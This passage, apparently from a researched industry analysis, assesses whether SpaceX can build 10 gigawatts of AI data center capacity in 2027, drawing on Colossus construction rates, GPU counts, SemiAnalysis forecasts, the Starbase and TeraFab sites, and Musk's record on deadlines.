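| Meta | – | Over 5 GW contracted in the first half of 2026, delivery dates not given; 2.5 GW under construction at two campuses (SemiAnalysis) |
| OpenAI | About 1.9 GW in use at the end of 2025 | About 7 GW from Microsoft over the whole agreement (Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues) |

Adding the rows together would give a misleading total, because OpenAI's capacity at Microsoft appears in both companies' rows and a contract signed in 2026 may not produce a working data center until 2028.

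SpaceX's lead in 2027 may also be smaller than the table suggests. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected SpaceX to spend $300 billion to $500 billion in 2027, at $50 billion per gigawatt. They expected Google and Amazon's cloud business to each spend about as much. At the same cost per gigawatt, Google and Amazon could each pay for 6 to 10 gigawatts. This estimate is rough, because their costs may differ and some of their money will go to sites that open later, but it agrees fairly well with the 6 to 7 gigawatts a year that the Wells Fargo figures imply for Google.

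SpaceX would be building about one and a half times as fast as Google in 2027. The comparison with everything Google has built since 1999 makes the difference look far greater because it includes many years when Google built more slowly. Google's data centers used more than twice as much electricity in 2025 as in 2022, so more than half of the increase in their use since 1999 came in those three years. Spread evenly since 1999, Google's 13 gigawatts come to less than half a gigawatt a year, and SpaceX's pace would be 16 to 18 times that.

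## How fast Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 were built

The best evidence of how fast SpaceX can build in 2027 is how fast it built its two complexes around Memphis. To add 10 gigawatts in a year, it would have to bring an average of about 830 megawatts online each month. Colossus 2 grew by an average of about 60 megawatts a month between the purchase of its first building and June 2026, and by perhaps 200 a month at its fastest.

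### Colossus 1: 122 days

The first quotes Musk received for building a data center were for 18 to 24 months, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a company blog post. xAI rejected that schedule and instead converted a former Electrolux factory in Memphis.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say xAI built Colossus 1's 300 megawatts in 122 days, or 75 megawatts a month. That rate is probably too high. The 122 days cover only the time until Colossus 1 began operating, when it had 100,000 GPUs, according to Introl. The site now has 230,000. If the first 100,000 drew a proportionate share of the power, they needed about 130 megawatts, and the rate was closer to 33 megawatts a month. Even so, xAI had a working data center more than a year earlier than it had been quoted.

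Colossus 1 is now slightly larger than the 300 megawatts usually cited. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates 340 megawatts for the computers alone, all of it used by Anthropic.

### What an existing building saves

Using an existing factory or warehouse saves a builder from having to level the ground, pour foundations and put up a frame, walls and a roof before much indoor work can start. The site usually has roads and drains as well. One crew can run pipes and cables inside almost at once while another installs cooling equipment and transformers outside. An existing building doesn't speed up the delivery of turbines, chillers or GPUs, however. According to *xAI’s AI Factories*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, Colossus showed how quickly dense GPU clusters can be installed in existing industrial buildings, but its power supply lagged behind the computers.

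Colossus 2 also began as a conversion. On March 7, 2025, xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and about 100 acres next to it. By August 22, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, had counted 119 chillers on the site, enough to cool roughly 200 megawatts, or about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, the generation before the GB300. They wrote that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, OpenAI and the data center builder Crusoe 15 months.

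The cooling equipment was in place before the data center was running. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a timeline based largely on satellite images, the site's gas turbines were still not fully connected on September 8. Epoch AI believes the first 110,000 GPUs were online by October 19, about seven and a half months after the purchase. If the 15 months for the other companies is also the time to working GPUs, xAI took about half as long.

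SpaceX's own figures fit the earlier date better than January 2026, when some press accounts say Colossus 2 came online. SpaceX's nameplate compute had reached 0.6 gigawatts by the end of September 2025, twice that of Colossus 1, so about 0.3 gigawatts of GPUs must already have been in place at Colossus 2.

### The five buildings of Colossus 2

Colossus 2 has since spread to five sites. Musk named the first one Macrohard, a joke on Microsoft. The other four are within about 1.2 miles of it, and Colossus 1 is about 8 miles away, according to *xAI*, a page in Baxtel's data center directory.

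| Building | Site | Work began | GPUs planned | Promised start | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macrohard | Memphis; former warehouse | March 2025 | 330,000 | 1 GW claimed in January 2026 | First 110,000 by October 2025 |
| Macroharder | Southaven; existing building | Around January 2026 | 220,000 | – | Probably by June 2026 |
| Minihard | Memphis; new four-story building | March 2026 | 220,000 | Around October 1, 2026 | Probably October 2026 |
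| Gun Range | Southaven; former police and fire training ground | Around September 2026 | About 210,000 | End of November 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Spam | Southaven; former food warehouse | Unclear | About 210,000 | December 2026 | Not confirmed |

The GPU numbers come from ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), a Russian summary of a report by the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. The summary gives only a combined figure of about 420,000 GPUs for Gun Range and Spam, which the table splits evenly.

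xAI bought the Macrohard warehouse in March 2025, but its size soon became a problem. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues listed four ways xAI could fit more than a gigawatt at Colossus 2. It could add a second floor to the 40-foot-high warehouse, build a smaller data center next door, buy more land, or use an unusual layout. xAI eventually put up another building nearby and bought more property across the state line.

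xAI announced **Macroharder** (which it writes as MACROHARDRR), a building in Southaven, Mississippi, in January 2026. On April 6, satellite images showed the first work on cooling for what Epoch AI calls Building 2, which is very likely Macroharder. By June 15, Epoch AI's estimate of the whole complex's power had risen from 490 to 946 megawatts. xAI therefore seems to have got most or all of the building's 220,000 GPUs running about five months after announcing it.

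**Minihard** matters most for the 2027 plan because it was Musk's first data center built on empty land, and SpaceX can't count on finding enough suitable warehouses for 10 gigawatts. The company applied for a permit for the $659 million building in March 2026, and SemiAnalysis' satellite images show its frame going up that month. According to Baxtel, the plan is for four stories totaling 312,000 square feet. With 220,000 GPUs, the building would draw about 440 megawatts, roughly twice as much per square foot as Macrohard.

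The lack of a ready-made building does not seem to have slowed SpaceX much. Minihard probably took six to seven months from the first steel to running GPUs. Macrohard's first phase took a little longer and was only half as large. The comparison favors Minihard, though, because its count leaves out ground preparation, while Macrohard's starts on the day of purchase. xAI also had a year of practice by then, and a power plant was already running nearby.

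**Gun Range** is almost certainly the property at 8425 Tulane Road in Southaven, where the city used to train its police and firefighters. Strebig (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*, reported that the city traded the 51-acre site for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new facilities. On September 1, 2026, city leaders approved plans for a data center of roughly 660,000 square feet on the site. SpaceX is constructing two single-story buildings, where it intends to train AI models.

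**Spam**, named after the canned meat once stored there, is a converted single-story warehouse on about 53 acres. SpaceX intends to use it for inference.

That difference in purpose affects how much work each site needs. In training, thousands of GPUs work on one model and combine their results after every small step. One slow GPU delays all the others, so the network must link any GPU to any other at very high speed, through several layers of switches. In inference, a copy of the model can often fit in one rack or a few. Each copy serves different users and exchanges little data with the rest. Spam can therefore use a simpler network, with less than half as much optical fiber as the training buildings.

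A simpler network should also be quicker to get working. It has fewer cables to lay and test, and a bad connection stops one copy of a model instead of holding up a training run across the building.

### Musk's GPU counts

In late September 2026, Musk said Colossus 2 had 550,000 GPUs, made up of 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, according to 卜 in the Chinese news report *马斯克放话：Colossus 2部署的英伟达芯片年底或增加一倍*. He expected another 220,000 GB300s to start running the following week and 220,000 more in November. A final 220,000 could follow by the end of December if things went well.

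The 550,000 GPUs equal the combined planned total for Macrohard and Macroharder. The next three batches correspond to Minihard, Gun Range and Spam, and would bring Colossus 2 to 1.21 million GPUs. That matches the figure of around 1.2 million that Musk gave in the autumn when he announced the last two sites. Morales's figure of nearly 1.44 million also includes the 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1: 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s.

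In August, Jin (2026) reported in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска*, a Russian news report, that 220,000 of the new GPUs would go to Minihard. In September, Jin linked the whole new shipment of 660,000 to Minihard, but the building is far too small for that many, and the smaller number matches the other sources.

The GPU counts also fit SpaceX's figures in gigawatts. The prospectus, as quoted by Epoch AI, gives 210 megawatts for the first 110,000 GB200s and 220 megawatts for the next 110,000 GB300s. That is about 2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the other equipment in the rack. At that rate:

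| GPUs | Power (GW) |
|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 0.3 |
| Colossus 2, the 550,000 in September | 1.1 |
| The 660,000 due by the end of 2026 | 1.3 |
| Total at the end of 2026 | 2.7 |

The first two rows add up to the 1.4 gigawatts that SpaceX reported for the end of June. By the end of September, it reported 1.7 gigawatts. The extra 0.3 gigawatts would be about 150,000 GPUs that workers had already installed, presumably in Minihard, but not yet switched on.

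The total of 2.7 gigawatts is within the range of 2.5 to 3 gigawatts that Musk forecast in October for the end of the year, but SpaceX would reach it only if every batch arrives on time. To reach 3 gigawatts, SpaceX would need about 150,000 more GPUs than Musk listed, unless the new GPUs draw more power than those in the prospectus.

### Promises and results

Musk claimed 1 gigawatt for Colossus 2 in January 2026, but Epoch AI estimated that only 239 megawatts were running at the time. The complex got close to a gigawatt in mid-June, five months after Musk's claim.

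The record for Minihard is better. In early August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected it to reach 450 to 500 megawatts that month, about five months after its frame started to rise in March. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the building was finished in about five months. But it still had to receive its GPUs on August 13, and in late September Musk was promising that they would start within a week or so.

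The exact day they started is unclear. Johnsen's estimate of 2 to 2.2 gigawatts for the end of October suggests that SpaceX had filled Minihard by then. A full Minihard would bring SpaceX to only about 1.8 gigawatts, so it was probably also installing roughly 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs in other buildings that month, most likely Gun Range or Spam.

If Minihard did start in October, it was a month or two later than SemiAnalysis had forecast but more than four months earlier than Epoch AI had expected. On August 12, Epoch AI forecast that Building 3, evidently Minihard, would be complete in late February 2027. Its latest satellite image, from June, showed a half-finished roof. Epoch AI's careful forecast would then have been too pessimistic about SpaceX, although Musk's own statement that year was much too optimistic.

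Gun Range had the tightest schedule. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reported that Musk announced Gun Range and Spam in the last week of October. He promised that Gun Range would be running by the end of November. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected construction to take about four months. No data hall at the new sites had walls by September 14, and four months from then would be mid-January 2027. To meet Musk's date, SpaceX would have had to put up the buildings and start the GPUs within about 11 weeks of September 14, less than half the time it needed for Minihard.

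That is possible, because single-story buildings go up faster than a four-story one and SpaceX may have prepared the ground before September. ServerNews reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator has accused the company of starting earthworks and construction at three sites before a stormwater permit covered them. But as of December 5, neither Musk nor SpaceX appears to have confirmed that Gun Range was running.

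Spam was due in December, so it is not late yet. It should be the easier of the two to finish because it is a conversion with a simple network, and SpaceX could conceivably open it first. Both sites also need electricity. On November 29, Musk wrote that workers were still connecting Colossus 2 to the regional grid, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), but he did not say which buildings the connection was for.

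### Megawatts per month

The table below shows the construction record as monthly rates. The rates for Colossus 2 as a whole are based on Epoch AI's estimates of the power available to the computers.

| Phase | Months | MW added | MW per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, if all of it was ready in 122 days | 4 | 300 | 75 |
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 GPUs only | 4 | About 130 | 33 |
| Colossus 2, purchase to first operation, March to October 2025 | 7.4 | 239 | 32 |
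| Colossus 2, October 2025 to April 2026 | 5.6 | 251 | 45 |
| Colossus 2, April to June 2026 | 2.3 | 456 | 198 |
| Minihard alone, March to about October 2026 | About 6.5 | About 440 | About 70 |
| All SpaceX sites, nameplate compute, January to September 2026 | 9 | 900 | 100 |
| Colossus 2, October to December 2026, if every batch is on time | 3 | 1,320 | 440 |
| SpaceX's target for 2027 | 12 | 10,000 | 833 |

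The rate of 198 megawatts a month in the spring of 2026 is the least certain of these rates. Epoch AI dates each step by the satellite image that shows it, and there is no image between January 13 and April 6. If the GPUs it counted in April started running in February, growth was steadier than it appears in the table. From October 2025 to June 2026, Colossus 2 grew by an average of 90 megawatts a month.

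Construction has sped up, mainly because SpaceX now works on several buildings at once. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Colossus 2 is adding about 2 gigawatts in just under a year, or roughly 170 megawatts a month. SpaceX would need five complexes growing at that rate to meet its 2027 target.

The last three months of 2026 are therefore a useful test of SpaceX's pace. If Minihard, Gun Range and Spam all start by the end of December, SpaceX will have started up an average of 440 megawatts of GPUs a month, a little over half the rate it needs. If only Minihard starts, the average will be about 150 megawatts a month, less than a fifth of that rate. Even the better result would partly reflect work from earlier in the year, since Minihard was already standing when the quarter began.

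Minihard also gives an idea of how much SpaceX would have to build at once. Ten gigawatts is about 23 buildings of its size. If each takes six and a half months from first steel to running GPUs, and SpaceX opens them at an even pace, it would need to have about 12 buildings, or 5.4 gigawatts, under construction at any moment. SemiAnalysis counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction at the start of November. If that includes Gun Range and Spam, which are supposed to open in 2026, only about 2.8 gigawatts will count toward the 10.

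SpaceX has limited room to start slowly and catch up later in the year. At Minihard's speed, it would have to start raising the frame of the last building by the middle of June 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think SpaceX can probably build faster now that it has built on empty land once. If it cut the time to four months, it could start the last building as late as the end of August and would need about 3.3 gigawatts under construction at a time.

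## SemiAnalysis's case for the target, and lower forecasts

The construction record around Memphis is the starting point of SemiAnalysis's argument that SpaceX can reach its target. The firm made the argument in its reports of August and November 2026. As a list of premises, it looks like this:

1. SpaceX builds data centers faster than any other company.
2. The United States has enough sites with suitable land, easy permits and natural gas.
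3. SpaceX can buy enough equipment to generate electricity from gas at those sites.
4. AI companies will pay so much for computing delivered quickly that SpaceX, with some help from Nvidia, can afford to build it.
5. Therefore SpaceX can have about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027 (August), or about 13 (November).

The conclusion needs all four premises. SemiAnalysis also seems less sure of 13 gigawatts than of 10. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues saw SpaceX as "on track" for 10, whereas Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote only that they thought 13 was possible.

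### What outsiders can check

Much of the evidence for these premises is available only to SemiAnalysis's paying customers. The free part of the August report ends just after the heading "How is this possible?"

| Premise | Public evidence | Evidence for paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Satellite images, permits, SpaceX's quarterly figures | Regular updates on each site |
| Sites | New buildings at Colossus 2, filings for Starbase | A list of all the sites SemiAnalysis considers suitable |
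| Gas generation | Growth of the power plant in Southaven | Equipment available each quarter from more than 30 suppliers |
| Prices and financing | SpaceX's reported cloud revenue | Models of prices, costs and SpaceX's funding |

The premise about speed has the best public support, but all the evidence comes from one metropolitan area. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues concede that building more than 10 gigawatts in a year "will be a different story," because SpaceX would have to search the whole country for land. They believe SpaceX has more than enough options, but only their customers can see the list of sites.

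For gas generation, the best public example is the Southaven plant, which SpaceX expanded from 27 turbines (about 495 megawatts) in February 2026 to 69 turbines (over 1.2 gigawatts) in July. SpaceX therefore added about 140 megawatts a month, a sixth of the rate needed to supply 10 gigawatts of computing in a year, even before counting power for cooling. The customers' list of available equipment may show that suppliers can deliver far more, but SpaceX would still have to get that equipment ahead of other buyers.

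The premise about money contains an error. SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to charge $30 billion to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, and says this would pay back the cost of construction in less than a year. But it also puts that cost at $50 billion per gigawatt, so payback would take 12 to 20 months even if the data center cost nothing to run, which would still be very fast.

In its public argument, SemiAnalysis also does not show that Nvidia could make enough GPUs for SpaceX in time. It mentions Nvidia mainly as a source of financing.

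### How much of the 13 gigawatts has a site

At the start of November, Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction and more than 9 gigawatts identified. If the 13 gigawatts are all new capacity, almost 4 are still unidentified and 9.4 are not yet under construction. If 13 gigawatts is instead SpaceX's total at the end of 2027, the GPUs it has already installed count toward it. The amount left to find would then depend on whether the 9 gigawatts include the existing data centers, which the report does not make clear.

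| | If the 9 GW are all new | If the 9 GW include existing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the end of 2027 | 13 | 13 |
| Installed by September 30, 2026 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Still to install | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Identified but not installed | 9 | 7.3 |
| **Not identified** | **2.3** | **4** |
| Under construction | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| **Not yet under construction** | **7.7** | **7.7** |

The 7.7 gigawatts are the more serious gap. At Minihard's pace, SpaceX would have to start building all of it by mid-June 2027. That means starting about a gigawatt of new construction, more than two Minihards, every month from early November. The 2.3 to 4 gigawatts without a known site would have to be among the later starts.

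The identified capacity is also hard to locate from public sources. SemiAnalysis expects Colossus 2 to reach 2.4 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian summary of press coverage of the November report. Colossus 1 has 0.3 gigawatts, and Starbase would have perhaps 1.2. These total 3.9 gigawatts, so even if the 9 gigawatts include everything already running, about 5 are elsewhere. SemiAnalysis may be right about those sites, but outsiders can't verify its claim.

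The proposed Colossus 3 campus in Arizona could close the gap on paper, but it may already be on SemiAnalysis's private list of sites. If so, it would add nothing to the 9 gigawatts.

### Starbase

Starbase, at the southern tip of Texas, is the best documented of the new sites outside Memphis, and SemiAnalysis found it early.

On September 8, 2026, a consulting firm asked Texas regulators on SpaceX's behalf to authorize 35 gas turbines with a combined output of about 748 megawatts. The filing did not mention a data center, but it gave the industry code for computer processing as the site's main activity. Six days later, SemiAnalysis told its customers about data centers at Starbase. The 956 Report, a local news site, described the filing on November 3 in *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026).

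Public confirmation followed within a week, when Reuters reported on a hearing notice for a gas power plant and supercomputing complex with an initial investment of $24 billion, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *SpaceX планує збудувати газову електростанцію та дата-центр у Техасі за $24 млрд* (2026). SemiAnalysis's customers had therefore known about the project for eight weeks by then.

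SemiAnalysis calls this "repurposing" the rocket campuses, but the turbines would stand about 13 miles west of the launch pad, near the Port of Brownsville, according to The 956 Report. Citing SpaceX's application, Marigny (2026) reports in *Cameron County rejects SpaceX tax break request* that the whole project would cover about 444 acres and employ an estimated 5,550 construction workers.

The site may hold two data centers. 凤凰网's *马斯克想把AI送上太空，却先在地球上打起了环保“算盘”* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on TechCrunch, describes one that would use conventional AI chips and run on gas turbines. The other, named after the Starmind satellites, would run on fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity without burning it. SpaceX requested a permit for 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells on November 13. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation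 in Texas* (2026), the facility is meant to train an AI model for the satellite network.

Starbase's existence is much more certain than its size. The table converts each piece of evidence into computing capacity, assuming that cooling and losses add a fifth to the computers' power use.

| Evidence | Computing it would suggest (GW) |
|---|---|
| $24 billion for the initial phases, at SemiAnalysis's $50 billion per GW | About 0.5 |
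| 748 MW of turbines | About 0.6 |
| SemiAnalysis's 2 GW of new sites, minus Gun Range and Spam | About 1.2 |
| 4.3 GW of fuel cells | About 3.6 |
| Tom's Hardware headline | 10 |

The first two estimates agree well, which suggests that the initial phases are about half the size of SemiAnalysis's apparent forecast. To get beyond that, SpaceX would need the fuel cells or another source of electricity. Walton (2026), in *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells*, connects the fuel cells to the $24 billion data center, but $24 billion would be far too little to fill 3.6 gigawatts with GPUs. Either the fuel cells are mostly for later phases or the $24 billion leaves out most of the computers.

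Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Starbase Permit Request Lists 4.3 GW of Bloom Energy Fuel Cells* (2026) notes that neither SpaceX nor Bloom Energy, the manufacturer, has confirmed a contract or delivery schedule for the fuel cells. The fuel cells might also replace the turbines instead of adding to them. Texas did approve the turbines on November 16.

The 10-gigawatt figure comes from the headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk wants to build a s $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer*. It is twice the combined output of the turbines and fuel cells in the filings. The headline may have confused the site's capacity with SpaceX's target for the whole company.

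SpaceX asked Cameron County to waive all property tax on the project for 10 years. The county's commissioners voted 3-2 on November 17 not to pursue the request (Edwards, 2026, *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center*). The vote makes the project more expensive but does not stop SpaceX from building. The city of Starbase plans to hold its own hearing on tax relief on December 9. The schedule is a bigger uncertainty for the 2027 target, since the September filing gave "TBD" for the start of both construction and operation.

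### TeraFab

TeraFab is a chip factory that Musk's companies plan to build as a joint venture in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. The county approved a tax break for it in June 2026. Musk's companies had committed $55 billion and might eventually spend $119 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Aggieland gives thumbs up to Terafab tax break* (2026).

Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that TeraFab "will likely also have a datacenter," which SpaceX would rent to other companies. Their public evidence is a video clip of SpaceX representatives talking to county officials. The clip may come from an August 5 meeting where SpaceX answered questions from commissioners and residents. *SpaceX Terafab representatives answer questions at Grimes County Commissioners Court* (Graves, 2026) describes that meeting. The local TV station that published the report listed "data center" among its topics, so the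 subject probably came up.

A remark at a meeting is much weaker evidence than the filings for Starbase. It can show that a company is considering a data center, but gives no firm size, power supply or opening date. Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe TeraFab as a project of more than 10 gigawatts. They give that figure for the chip factory, so it should not count toward the 10 gigawatts of data centers planned for 2027.

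Construction at TeraFab has only just begun. In early December, *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) put the cost of the first phase at more than $16.8 billion. A data center there could still open in 2027 if SpaceX built it as fast as Minihard, since it would not have to wait for the factory. For now, TeraFab is best left out of counts of capacity under construction.

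### How far to trust SemiAnalysis

SemiAnalysis has a good record of spotting SpaceX's projects early. It found Starbase, and it told customers about the building now called Minihard and the possible order for 2027 six weeks before Musk gave his target. Its forecasts haven't always been too high. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected SpaceX to have 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026, but SpaceX seems to have reached that around the end of October.

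Finding a building is easier than predicting when it will start working, and SemiAnalysis was probably a month or two too optimistic about Minihard. An error of that size matters for a plan tied to a single year, because SpaceX would have to add an average of about 1.7 gigawatts every two months in 2027, as much as it had installed in total up to September.

The firm also has a commercial interest in making a bold forecast about Musk, because it attracts more readers than a cautious one and both reports advertise the firm's databases. But customers who pay for site data want it to be right, and some can compare it with their own information. The commercial interest is therefore more likely to bias the headlines and free articles than the site counts.

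The headline of the August SemiAnalysis article by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues now says the plan will bring SpaceX $300 billion of annualized revenue, but a news aggregator's copy says $500 billion. The copy also misspells "Triple-Digits" in the subtitle, and the current version does not, so SemiAnalysis appears to have lowered the figure after publication. The difference may come from how much of the new capacity is assumed to earn money. Ten gigawatts at $50 billion each would bring in $500 billion if SpaceX rented out all of it. In the current version, SemiAnalysis assumes that only half of the capacity added in 2027 earns money. That half would bring in $250 billion, and older data centers could supply the other $50 billion.

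SemiAnalysis deserves credit for the correction, but a $200 billion change shows how much these revenue figures depend on assumptions. The correction does not affect the count of buildings.

Articles in Tom's Hardware and ServerNews rely on the same SemiAnalysis report, so they add no independent support for the target. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's* calls the plan doable "if the stars align" and attributes the November analysis to "Semiaccurate," which is a different publication. ServerNews repeated the wrong name.

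### Morgan Stanley and other lower forecasts

Adam Jonas, the Morgan Stanley analyst who questioned Musk about the target in August, had earlier published a much lower forecast. He expected SpaceX to have about 8 gigawatts in 2028 and 16 by 2030, very little of it in space. Wang reports these figures in *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*, a blog post about the bank's report.

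If SpaceX grew evenly from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 8 at the end of 2028, it would have 4 to 5 gigawatts at the end of 2027. On that path, it would reach Musk's 13 gigawatts in early 2030, more than two years late.

Jonas's forecast dates from before Musk announced his target, and he may have raised it since. Other analysts raised theirs after the August call. The average forecast for SpaceX's AI capital spending in 2026 rose by 39 percent, according to *SpaceX postQ*, a research note from S&P Global (Patra and Kapadia, 2026). SpaceX also reported third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, when analysts had expected $13 billion. Analysts have been too cautious about SpaceX so far, but these figures don't show how many gigawatts it can build.

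Part of the disagreement is about prices. Jonas forecast total revenue of $319 billion in 2030, including $120 billion from Starlink. Wang calculated that this leaves less than $12 billion a year for each gigawatt of computing, and objected that Jonas had assumed a collapse in prices. But $12 billion is roughly what SemiAnalysis itself considers a conservative rental price for GB300s today. Jonas's figure would mean SpaceX eventually earns an ordinary price for its computing. SemiAnalysis expects it to keep charging 2.5 to 4 times as much through 2027, because AI companies are short of capacity.

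Both could be right, since a shortage can last through 2027 and end by 2030. The price affects construction because SpaceX needs the income, or lenders' confidence in it, to pay for the next buildings. If the premium disappeared early, SpaceX might build more slowly even if it had plenty of land and turbines.

Electricity supply is another reason for a lower forecast. Wang is enthusiastic about SpaceX's plans and thinks Jonas's revenue forecast is far too low, but he finds 8 gigawatts reasonable for 2028 to 2030. He counted about 8.5 gigawatts of power, including 2 gigawatts already installed and the gas turbines he believed SpaceX had ordered or could get from suppliers. SemiAnalysis later counted more than 8 gigawatts under Musk's control, which is close to Wang's total but less than 13 gigawatts of computing would need.

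Knuhtsen and colleagues also mention "a lot of pushback from folks calling it impossible," but they don't name these critics or give their reasons. They reply that SpaceX already has 3.6 gigawatts under construction. This is good evidence that SpaceX is seriously trying, but weaker evidence that it can get enough GPUs or electricity, because a company can put up a building before it has either.

### Musk's record on dated promises

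Musk has often been late. The table includes some of his best-known promises at other projects along with those about SpaceX's AI business.

| Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First flight of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket | 2013 | February 2018 |
| A 100-megawatt Tesla battery in South Australia | Within 100 days of the contract, in 2017 | On time |
| 5,000 Tesla Model 3 cars a week | End of 2017 | End of June 2018 |
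| Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed; Tesla began a small service in 2025 |
| 1 GW at Colossus 2 | Claimed as finished in January 2026 | Almost reached in mid-June |
| Minihard in operation | About October 1, 2026 | Probably October |
| Gun Range in operation | End of November 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Over 2 GW of compute | End of 2026 | Probably reached around the end of October |
| $100 billion of annualized revenue | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
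| Satellites with 1 GW of computing a year | Late 2027 | Not yet due |

The revenue target, which Patra and Kapadia attribute to SpaceX's management, looks difficult to meet. SpaceX would need to take in $8.3 billion in December, compared with an average of $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter. The satellite target comes from *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (Uko, 2026).

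The robotaxis and Falcon Heavy were years late. Tesla had not yet solved self-driving when Musk promised robotaxis, and SpaceX found it much harder than expected to combine three boosters into one rocket. The Model 3 was six months late because Tesla struggled to mass-produce a car that already worked. Musk's data center promises are more like his Model 3 promise. SpaceX knows how to build a data center and has to build many more, so delays of months are more likely than years.

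SemiAnalysis points to Musk's data centers rather than directly answering the objection about his broader record. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that in September 2025, when they called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt data center, others still dismissed on-site gas power as a science experiment. Musk's data center record is more relevant to this plan, though it is short and includes one claim that was five months early.

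At the planned average of 833 megawatts a month, a five-month delay would leave SpaceX with about 8.8 gigawatts at the end of 2027. That is almost a third below Musk's target, but about twice as much as Jonas's forecast implies.

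## Whether 200,000 Nvidia GPUs a month are enough

SpaceX's data centers count toward its target only once they hold GPUs. On the October 20 call, Musk said he expected about 200,000 GPUs a month. If they were all GB300s, the main chip SpaceX is installing in 2026, a year at that pace would add about 5 gigawatts, half of what he promised for 2027. If they were all from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, the total would be perhaps 7 to 8.4 gigawatts. To reach 10, SpaceX needs more GPUs than Musk named, and many other companies want Nvidia's GPUs too.

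### What Musk promised

The 200,000 figure comes from Musk's prepared remarks. In all three transcripts that Cape Fear Advisors compared, he expects "roughly 200,000 GB300s online per month." In 金融界's translation, he expects that many in each remaining month of 2026 and the same pace in 2027, when most of the new GPUs would be Vera Rubin. He didn't say when that pace would end.

Musk returned to the subject when a JPMorgan analyst asked about it. Two transcripts of his answer give 220,000 GPUs a month and the third gives 20,000. Cape Fear Advisors ruled out the lower figure because capacity was growing too fast in October for so few GPUs. Each batch in Musk's September schedule for Colossus 2 is also 220,000 GPUs, so the monthly figure looks like that schedule restated as a rate.

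"Online" suggests GPUs in service, which is a stronger promise than GPUs delivered or installed. The Chinese translation uses "deployed", and SpaceX's nameplate figures count GPUs once they are installed. The count of installed GPUs can run a month or so ahead of the count in service, as it probably did at Minihard.

This pace is new for SpaceX, which added 0.3 gigawatts, or about 150,000 GPUs, in the whole third quarter. Johnsen's estimate of 2 to 2.2 gigawatts for the end of October implies that SpaceX added 150,000 to 250,000 GPUs in October, so it may already have reached the promised rate once. To maintain that rate, it would have to install about 93 racks a day, or one GPU every 13 seconds, which is slightly faster than Amazon installs AI chips of all kinds.

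### From GPUs to gigawatts

Minihard, the four-story building at Colossus 2, is a convenient place to measure how much power each GPU needs. It has room for 220,000 GPUs, and SemiAnalysis put its capacity at 450 to 500 megawatts:

450 MW ÷ 220,000 ≈ 2.0 kW per GPU

500 MW ÷ 220,000 ≈ 2.3 kW per GPU

Like nameplate compute, this includes all the computing equipment but not cooling. The higher figure may be slightly too high, because a building can have more capacity than its machines use.

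Dividing a rack's power by its number of GPUs gives a similar figure. A rack of 72 GPUs draws 135 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, and the network and storage equipment in other racks would bring that to 2 or slightly more. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate of 1.29 gigawatts for 670,000 GPUs at the Memphis sites. That is also 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, but the average includes the older GPUs at Colossus 1, which use less power. Without that site's 230,000 GPUs and 340 megawatts, the average rises to about 2.2 kilowatts.

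Cape Fear Advisors used a wider range, 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts per GPU, and calculated that 200,000 to 220,000 GPUs a month would add 0.28 to 0.44 gigawatts. The 1.4-kilowatt figure is too low for a GB300, whose share of the rack's power alone is 1.9 kilowatts. At 2.0 to 2.3 kilowatts each, 200,000 GPUs a month would add 0.40 to 0.46 gigawatts a month, or 4.8 to 5.5 gigawatts a year. To add 10 gigawatts in 2027, SpaceX would need 360,000 to 420,000 GB300s a month, about twice what Musk promised.

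### How Vera Rubin changes the answer

A Vera Rubin rack also holds 72 GPUs, but each draws more power. Before the launch, the trade press estimated that the rack would draw about 190 kilowatts in a power-saving mode and 230 in a high-performance mode. Dividing by 72 and adding a tenth for equipment in other racks gives 2.9 to 3.5 kilowatts per GPU. These numbers are less certain than those for the GB300, because SpaceX has not yet reported on a Vera Rubin building.

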